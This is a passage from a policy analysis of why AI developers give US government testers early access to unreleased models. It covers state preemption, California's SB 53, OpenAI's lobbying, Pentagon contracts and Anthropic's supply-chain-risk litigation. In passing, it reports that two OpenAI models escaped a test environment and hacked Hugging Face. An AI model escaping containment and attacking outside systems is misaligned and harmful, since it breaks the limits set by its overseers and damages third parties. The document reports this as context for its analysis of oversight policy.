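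Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) were more optimistic about voluntary action in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, people who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it, and companies clean up just enough that campaigning isn't worth the trouble. The campaigners decide whether to stop, so they shouldn't end up worse off. The economists also found that companies cut toxic releases faster where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that the threat of regulation works.

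Early access doesn't fit this model very well. Campaigners can look up how much of a chemical a factory releases, but they can't easily find out what CAISI learned from an unreleased model or what the developer did about it. They might give up on a law in return for something worth much less than they think.

Companies also have a free-rider problem, because all of them benefit when a law fails, including those that gave no access. Suppose there are five developers like the one in the example, and each that gives access lowers the law's chances by four percentage points. If all five take part, the chances fall from 40% to 20% and each company is better off by 10. But each company's own participation saves it only 4 and costs it 10, so none of them volunteers. The problem is smaller if legislators judge the whole industry by one prominent company, or if only the companies that take part benefit.

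Another argument for voluntary commitments is that they can make development safer without punishing harmless risks. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a short race in which careful developers spend more and move more slowly, while careless ones risk losing their winnings to a disaster. If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast, cutting corners benefits the individual but harms the group when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. At lower risks, haste benefits everyone in the model, so punishing it does harm. Results were better when developers could choose whether to promise safety and only those who broke the promise were punished.

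Punishing developers that break their commitments is essential in the paper's model, because some promise safety only to exploit partners who keep their word. CAISI has announced no penalty for a developer that signs an agreement and then withholds an AI model. The paper therefore supports a firmer voluntary agreement than the American one.

### OpenAI's offer to the White House

From the start, OpenAI connected early access with the question of who should regulate AI. When it signed its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, California legislators were finishing SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it was important for pre-release testing to happen "at the national level". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, but his main stated objection was that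 it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were.

OpenAI proposed an explicit exchange on March 13, 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested a voluntary partnership in which the federal government would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate", and would receive them "in exchange for providing the private sector relief" from 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. The figure covered bills on any AI-related subject, and many such bills have nothing to do with frontier models.

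Under the proposal, the Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, and could test models on secure federal premises. Companies would receive classified information about threats, protection for anything confidential they shared, and an easier path to government contracts. Those that took part would also get "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Newsom had already vetoed it.

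Limiting the protection to participants would have dealt with the free-rider problem, since a developer that refused access would still have faced the state laws. But the Commerce Department couldn't have provided that protection, because preemption would take an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the polluter bargains with a regulator that has something to offer, whereas CAISI can't promise developers what Congress or California will do.

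The submission is good evidence that OpenAI wanted relief from state laws and saw access as something to trade for it, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI gave access for that reason. The company had agreed to share its models seven months earlier without getting relief, and it kept sharing them when Congress did not provide it. OpenAI may have hoped to get relief later. Withdrawing would also have undermined its own argument that voluntary federal testing made state laws unnecessary.

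Federal preemption looked unlikely after July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a multiyear provision that would have discouraged states from enforcing AI laws. OpenAI then made its case directly to California.

### The letter to California

By August 2025 California legislators were considering SB 53, a milder successor to the vetoed bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. The European code is voluntary and helps companies show they are following the EU AI Act. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it already had its agreement with CAISI,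 so it would have complied without doing anything new for California.

Lehane justified this by citing the federal government's expertise in national security. That expertise is a good reason to leave the testing of dangerous capabilities to CAISI, but a poor reason to let a CAISI agreement substitute for SB 53. The bill covered what companies must publish and report, and did not require California to test models. Even if CAISI tested a model thoroughly, Californians might learn nothing about how its developer handles accidents.

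The proposal would also have rewarded companies for signing an agreement with CAISI, whether or not they then sent it their models on time. CAISI and the developers can change their agreements without California's permission, as they did before May 2026. The European code was a better substitute because it covers much of the same ground as SB 53, but a company with a CAISI agreement wouldn't have needed to sign it.

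### What SB 53 granted

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, seven weeks after the letter. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Steptoe, these companies must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks and update it at least yearly. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, and protect employees who reveal serious dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

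Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The final law omits the outside audits and the "kill switch" that earlier proposals would have required. 林 (2026) points out in *OpenAI要監控訓練AI，法案補什麼* that the law also doesn't require companies to get the state's approval before a release.

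OpenAI got very little of what it had asked for. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then follow those standards instead. A testing agreement with CAISI is none of these. A designated federal rule would excuse a developer only from California's incident reporting, so the developer would still have to publish its framework and model reports. The model reports must describe the role of outside evaluators, so a developer can mention CAISI's tests there, but the tests don't exempt it from any requirement.

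Avoiding SB 53 alone was probably not worth much to OpenAI, because a company of its size can easily afford the penalties and it was already publishing much of what the law requires. It had more to gain from setting a precedent that a federal agreement satisfies any state's law on frontier models, because other states might copy it.

### The 2026 blueprint

By June 2026 OpenAI wanted the federal government to require testing. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress make CAISI a permanent body, fund it properly and, once it had enough staff and expertise, have it evaluate the most capable models before release. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

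Under this plan, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. It would also have to finish within a legal time limit. If it ran late because it was short of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI had also changed its position on liability. In 2025 it asked for liability protection for companies that took part, but it now wrote that the rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors". The proposed federal law would also include the main elements of state legislation in California, New York and Illinois, and would require annual independent audits, which SB 53 does not. OpenAI still wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same frontier safety risks. States could still legislate on other matters, such as protecting children and managing electricity.

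Requiring every leading developer to undergo testing solves the free-rider problem. The blueprint's requirement would have added little to the burden on OpenAI, which was already giving CAISI early access, and it would have protected the company from rivals that saved time by skipping the tests. It also wouldn't have given CAISI the power that developers have most reason to fear.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, pointed out that the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity, since an agency without the staff to keep up with every release would miss its deadlines and the models would come out anyway. The institute also worried that states could lose their laws before a working federal system replaced them, because Congress can displace state laws quickly but CAISI would need years to develop reliable tests and standards for auditors.

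OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with a "comprehensive federal framework in place", but it also wanted mandatory evaluation to wait until CAISI was ready. If Congress put preemption and mandatory evaluation in the same act, preemption could take effect first. Legislators could prevent this by keeping state laws in force until CAISI was able to do the evaluations.

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that Congress later turns into a national one. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for agreeing on the essentials. He also warned states against taking on national security risks or highly technical reviews, which he wanted to leave to federal experts. By then the company had accepted state laws it once hoped to avoid, but it still wanted the federal government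 to handle model testing.

### How other developers behaved

Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement as OpenAI on the same day in 2024, but it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while Newsom could still have vetoed the bill. Anthropic said it would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones but didn't want to wait for Washington. 林 reports that Anthropic later said voluntary commitments need a public minimum standard, because companies might otherwise change them under competitive pressure.

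The law may have cost Anthropic little, since it already published a safety framework, and it might even have gained if rivals had to do more. In that case, avoiding the law gave it no reason to offer early access. In the formula above, a company volunteers if A < (p − q)L. If L is close to zero or negative, the benefit can't justify giving access, and Anthropic must have had some other reason to share its models.

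Anthropic went further in June 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint. It proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A company risks little by proposing a strict law if Congress is unlikely to pass it, so this is weaker evidence than the endorsement of a bill that was about to become law. Still, it would be odd for a company to propose this if it shared its models to make regulation look unnecessary.

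In March 2025 Google also asked the White House to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules" on frontier AI, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. It had no announced agreement with the American institute at the time, and its agreement with CAISI came 14 months later. Google may have decided in the meantime that access would help its case, but evidently a developer can lobby for preemption without giving the American government formal early access.

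In an August 2026 LinkedIn post, OpenAI's global affairs team called on California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against the year before, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to watch for serious incidents while they train and evaluate models, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

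The company may have learned from the incident or wanted to repair its reputation. The new rules would also have been harder on competitors, since OpenAI had already started to put such safeguards in place, at what it described as great cost to its research. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller companies might not be able to absorb these costs as easily. The request also fitted reverse federalism. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* that OpenAI presented compatible state laws as a possible basis for a national standard while there was no substantial federal legislation.

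A desire to avoid state laws helps to explain what OpenAI asked for in 2025, but the company had begun giving early access before it made those requests. It was still giving CAISI early access in the summer of 2026, when it was no longer trying to escape SB 53.

### The case for one federal standard

A developer can support regulation and still want preemption. A model released in the United States is available in every state at once, so a strict state in effect regulates the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Alla Valente, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that leaving AI to the states could produce 50 very different sets of rules. Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, made a similar complaint when it asked Newsom to veto SB 53.

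The federal government is also better suited to testing than the states are, because fifty states couldn't each build an equivalent of CAISI. If several states demanded early access, developers would have to send unreleased models to many more places, which would increase the risk of leaks without improving the tests.

These arguments are stronger against state testing than against state disclosure laws. A developer can use one published safety framework in California, New York and Illinois if their laws have similar requirements. Lehane wrote in July 2026 that the three states had aligned on the core elements. OpenAI also worried about the burden on start-ups, but SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. So the patchwork seems to be a smaller problem for frontier safety than one might expect from the count of 781 bills, though it could get worse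 as more states legislate.

Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states add to it. This would give the public a national baseline but wouldn't guarantee developers uniform rules. OpenAI wants federal law to be the upper limit as well, at least for frontier safety. States then couldn't make up for a weak or outdated federal law. OpenAI's own request to California, made a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, illustrates why quick state legislation can be useful.

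### The accord and the blocked bill

On June 2, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It begins with the regulation of frontier models and the role of CAISI. The draft would preempt state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

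Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Lehane called the proposal "a productive step forward" and found many of its provisions worth supporting, but did not fully endorse it.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to make early access compulsory. In July he planned a bill requiring government tests of the most advanced models (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). On September 29 he asked the Senate to pass a pared-down bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release (Roll Call,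 *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. A single objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the outcome doesn't show how many senators opposed mandatory testing. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley, supported it. Cruz told the Senate that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that federal standards must also deal with "the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

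On the day Cruz blocked the bill, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks developers to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. It creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

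None of the four steps requires a company to show the government an unreleased model. A legislator who accepted the accord in place of Warner's bill would therefore give up guaranteed early access and get audits that the companies arrange themselves.

Some evidence suggests that the accord made legislation seem less urgent. According to Roll Call, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, pointed to the companies' "statement of principles" that day and did not commit to a bill. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

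But Trump and Johnson were already reluctant to regulate AI, and Cruz's reported objections to Warner's bill didn't include the accord. Two weeks earlier, technology executives had been calling for regulation while Trump and Congress held back, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). When Congress is unlikely to act, a company has little to gain by making a federal law look unnecessary. The accord also left open turning its steps into law later, which would suit companies that want a national standard based on what they already do.

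Meanwhile, Cruz was negotiating his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In mid-September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on companies and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. OpenAI was the developer most supportive of the bipartisan talks in Cruz's committee, according to Gold and Wu (2026) in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

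If the draft came from those talks, as seems likely, OpenAI was willing to support negotiations over a power to block releases, even though its own blueprint had rejected such a power. It may have cared more about preemption than about keeping that power out of the bill, or expected to remove it later. The talks had stalled by September 29, and Cruz said the committee could take up a bill only after the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

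### Preemption in December 2026

Congress still hasn't passed a law that generally preempts state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't displace them by executive order alone. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws either, but could lead to a federal standard.

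States are still writing new rules. California lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). That would go further than SB 53, which doesn't require outside audits. After more than two years of voluntary federal testing, these lawmakers evidently still don't think they can leave frontier AI to the federal government.

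## Government contracts and national-security favor

Even if early access doesn't win a developer favorable laws, it might win government customers. The US government buys an enormous amount of software. It can also offer things that no private customer can, such as security clearances, classified warnings about attackers, and, for American companies, some protection from foreign rivals. A developer might show officials its unreleased models in the hope of getting any of these.

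A developer might give a government early access on the explicit understanding that contracts will follow. It would then probably end the access if they didn't, and the model's quality would hardly matter. Early access might instead serve as a demonstration, with no promises on either side. Officials who have watched a model find a serious software flaw may want to buy it. A developer hoping for such a sale would try to reach agencies that have money and a use for the model, and it would gain only if the model did well.

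Safety tests can be a very good way to demonstrate a model's capabilities to potential government customers. If CAISI finds that a model can write working exploits, an official who protects hospitals will take the result as a warning, but an official who runs cyber operations may want the model. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend the test as a sales pitch. The developer's motive is hard to detect because a company that wants only safety testing would submit the same model to the same tests as a company that wants customers.

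### What OpenAI asked for

The clearest written evidence of this motive is OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, which also asked for preemption of state laws. In it, Lehane proposed that the government encourage companies to join its voluntary testing partnership by offering them "glide paths" to government contracts, including some national-security work. The proposed exchange was explicit but loose, since a glide path makes contracts easier to win without guaranteeing them.

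Participants would also receive "classified threat intelligence" to help them deal with cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and with economic espionage by China. A company that foreign spies are targeting could use such information and can't buy it. The request overlaps with the wish for technical help, but it also concerns the company's own security, which a developer could want to protect without caring much about the safety of its models.

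In a separate chapter, Lehane described the obstacles to selling AI to the government. FedRAMP, the main federal approval process for cloud software, took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers. A facility clearance, which a company needs for classified work, could take a year or longer. He asked for faster versions of both. He also wanted the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data, for jobs such as geospatial intelligence and secret nuclear work that have no commercial market, and to help secure the chips and construction the models would require. Lehane did not limit any of these proposals to companies that shared their models.

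In the submission, OpenAI also asked for help against Chinese competitors. The testing partnership would have examined foreign models for back doors (hidden ways in for an attacker), and OpenAI wanted allied countries to ban Chinese equipment and models that created security risks. CAISI does assess Chinese models, as it did with GLM-5.2. If it finds faults in them, every American developer benefits, including those that have never given CAISI access to their own models, so the hope of such findings is a poor reason for any one company to give access.

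OpenAI evidently regarded contracts as a fitting reward for access and was willing to say so publicly. But it had agreed to share its models before anyone offered it an easier path to them. Lehane argued that the government should do more to attract companies, which suggests that the existing rewards were small.

### Who won contracts, and when

On July 14, 2025, four months after OpenAI's submission, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to MeriTalk, the companies were to help the department develop "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out multi-step tasks. Only two of the four companies had formal agreements with the American testing institute at the time.

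| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | Pentagon award of July 2025 | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 29, 2024 | Up to $200 million | Access agreement 10½ months before the award |
| Anthropic | August 29, 2024 | Up to $200 million | Access agreement 10½ months before the award |
| Google | May 5, 2026 | Up to $200 million | Access agreement almost 10 months after the award |
| xAI | May 5, 2026 | Up to $200 million | Access agreement almost 10 months after the award |
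| Microsoft | May 5, 2026 | Not among the four | No comparison possible |

The Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. If early access helped companies win contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic should have done better than the other two. Google and xAI might have shared models informally before they signed, but nothing public suggests that the Pentagon required it. The Pentagon seems to have wanted the leading American developers, whether or not they had dealt with the testers in the Commerce Department.

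Given the dates, contracts could have led to access. By May 2026 Google and xAI had Pentagon business to protect, and they had just seen the government cut off another supplier. Signing with CAISI was an easy way to look cooperative. Executive Order 14409 increased this incentive a month later, because its voluntary 30-day review may be an unofficial requirement for companies that hold or want federal contracts, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*. In August, technology companies were pitching ideas to the White House "to keep federal contracts flowing", according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

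However, the administration has attached a different condition to contracts. On June 5, 2026, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A developer could give the government every model a month early and still lose its contracts under that directive. Much the same had already happened to Anthropic.

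### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already supplying the military before the dispute began. American intelligence and defense agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in August 2025 it agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

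The vetting must have begun by August 2024, so Anthropic was already seeking classified work around the time it signed its early-access agreement. One would expect this timing if the company hoped access would help its sales. But the agreement and the classified work could also have coincided without being connected, because Anthropic's models had become capable enough to interest both intelligence agencies and safety testers.

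Anthropic's contract terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the military used the model.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all of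 its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Or he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

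Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a memo to employees, Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater" and said the administration disfavored Anthropic partly because the company supported AI regulation.

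OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the testing institute on the same day and won equal awards, so early access can't explain why one gained a Pentagon deal just as the other lost its place.

Other agencies quickly followed the president's order. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic on its nuclear classifier, told the company to stop work. Offices in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, removed Anthropic's products from their systems. Even so, a renegotiated version of CAISI's early-access agreement with the company was still in force in May, so the government could evidently keep testing Anthropic's models after it stopped being a customer.

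### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, 2026, the first time an American company had received the label, according to Chatham House. He did so under two laws, and challenges to the designation go to a different court under each. Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9.

In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticizing them. She cited a March 4 email in which the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Michael sent it two days after writing the memorandum that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are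 opaque. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on procurement security. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority was concerned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

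The rulings conflict partly because the laws define the risk differently. The law at issue before Lin refers to sabotage by an "adversary". The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that a company's good intentions made no difference, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic had shown Lin that it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The majority replied that the military would need newer models, whose behavior Anthropic would shape through training.

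The courts also disagreed about why officials had acted against Anthropic. Lin thought they were retaliating for public criticism, while the majority in Washington thought they were responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the 2018 law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Whether Anthropic had shared its unreleased models did not matter in any of these accounts.

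The Pentagon's position has some merit. The America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration's views, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander may reasonably want to know before an operation that the software will work. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop military contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, as Hegseth had tried to do.

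Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. While it is, Anthropic has the benefit of Lin's ruling, but the 2018 law keeps it out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

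### Mythos and the National Security Agency

Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, on April 7, 2026, less than six weeks after Trump's order. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model. It then gave government partners access and paid for work to secure critical software, at no cost to its national security customers. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together.

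Around this time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use Mythos, as Lin's order notes. The NSA, the government's main electronic spying agency, is part of the Defense Department. By July, while another part of the department was fighting Anthropic in court, the company's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use the model in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House.

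The Pentagon had allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so the NSA wasn't necessarily breaking the rules. But it is odd to adopt a supplier's newest model while getting rid of its older ones. Lin said the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

Early access seems to have helped Anthropic much more by showing the government what its model could do than by earning favor in return. Anthropic had given the government early access for over a year and a half, but this did not stop the president from banning its products. The government came back when Anthropic had a model it badly wanted. Hegseth's remark about having many other suppliers was a strong argument in February, when several companies could offer something similar to Claude, but it would have been less convincing in April.

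Anthropic's behavior is harder to interpret. If it had been giving the government access to win contracts, it had good reason to stop in March, but it did the opposite. It may have been trying to win the government back, since it was in court over lost business. It had also just made a model capable of hacking that it considered too dangerous to release, and it might have warned officials even if it had nothing to sell them. Both motives could have applied. Being in demand also did not protect Anthropic from further restrictions, because in June the administration barred foreign nationals from its newest models for over two weeks.

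### What the contracts are worth

Anthropic's two-year Pentagon award could bring in at most about $100 million a year, and the department need not spend that much. By late May 2026, the company's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached $47 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The award's maximum annual value would have been about 0.2% of that. Futurum Group cautions that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of some rivals, but halving the figure would only raise the share to about 0.4%. At the end of 2025, when run-rate revenue was $9 billion, the share was about 1%.

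These figures don't cover everything Anthropic sells to the government, which also includes sales through partners and contractors and a separate agreement with the General Services Administration. Still, a company of this size would hardly share its most valuable secrets for $100 million a year. A smaller developer might, and so might one that expected the much bigger projects Lehane described, with custom models and government help to secure the computers for them.

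Losing the government's favor could cost a developer far more than the award is worth. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A $3 billion loss would be 30 times the award's maximum annual revenue. Much of the risk came from customers outside the government. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

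Anthropic was asking a court for relief when it made this estimate, so it had an incentive to choose a high number. But it repeated the general point to investors, who might sue if it misled them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government's attitude could damage its relations with customers, according to *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), which adds that companies often give such warnings. The company's October filing also lists the Pentagon among its risk factors, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

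For the largest developers, avoiding a ban is a better financial reason to cooperate than winning a contract. But early access may not be a good way to avoid a ban, since Anthropic had been giving it all along.

The prospect of contracts also does little to explain access outside the United States. A developer looking for sales should favor governments in proportion to what they might buy. The American agreements fit this pattern, but the British government is a much smaller customer, and UK AISI got access to some models before the American institute had signed its first agreement.

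### Customers as testers

On a more favorable view, government contracts and testing complement each other, because officials who use a model every day may understand its risks better than testers who have it for a week. CDAO made a similar argument for the 2025 awards. According to MeriTalk, it said the awards would broaden the department's "use of and experience in" frontier AI and help the companies understand national security problems.

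Customers learn things that testers miss. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its staff's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. CAISI often tests versions with reduced safeguards, so it could easily have missed the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also evaluate each new Claude model before deploying it, using prompts that imitate real work. An agency that uses Mythos against well-defended foreign networks presumably learns more about what the model can do than anyone could from a practice exercise.

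A government customer mostly wants to know whether the model will do what the customer asks. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic allowed too few uses of Claude, but an official responsible for public safety might have seen the same restrictions as an advantage. A spy agency also has mixed interests when a model finds a flaw in widely used software, because it may prefer to exploit the flaw, while the public would be safer if the software's maker fixed it.

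A commercial relationship can also distort officials' judgment of risk. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for secret work and had identified no supply-chain risk before March 2, 2026. Its assessment changed within days of the failed negotiation, with no new evidence that Claude had become more dangerous. According to ABC News, the appeals court accepted that Anthropic's restrictions and the unsettled contract gave the Pentagon reason to doubt Claude's reliability in military operations. But the public can learn little about the model from an assessment that depends on how contract talks are going.

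Keeping the testers separate from the buyers would help. They were largely separate when CAISI did most of the early testing. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps decide which models the early-access framework covers. The agency has a key role in the testing program and wants access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Participating companies will show their unreleased models to an agency that may also want to use them.

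## When voluntary access is given under pressure

Early access in the United States is legally voluntary because a company can refuse without breaking a rule or owing a fine. In a stricter sense, it is voluntary only if officials won't make the company worse off for refusing. A restaurant owner has no legal duty to give the health inspector free meals, but might do so anyway if the inspector had recently closed another restaurant without explaining why. Developers may likewise give early access because they fear what officials could do if they refused.

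### Offers, threats and baselines

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in his 1969 essay *Coercion*, distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with what the other person could otherwise expect, which philosophers call the baseline. An offer improves on the baseline, while a threat worsens it. A mugger makes a threat, because the victim expected to keep both wallet and life. A shop selling a coat makes an offer, because a customer who refuses is no worse off than before.

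The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day. One morning the owner proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him, because the slave should never be beaten. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

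Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book also called *Coercion*, used the moral baseline. In his account, a proposal is coercive if refusing would leave people worse off than they have a right to be and they have no reasonable choice but to accept. He therefore didn't consider an ordinary plea bargain coercive. The defendant's options are bad, but the prosecutor is entitled to go to trial.

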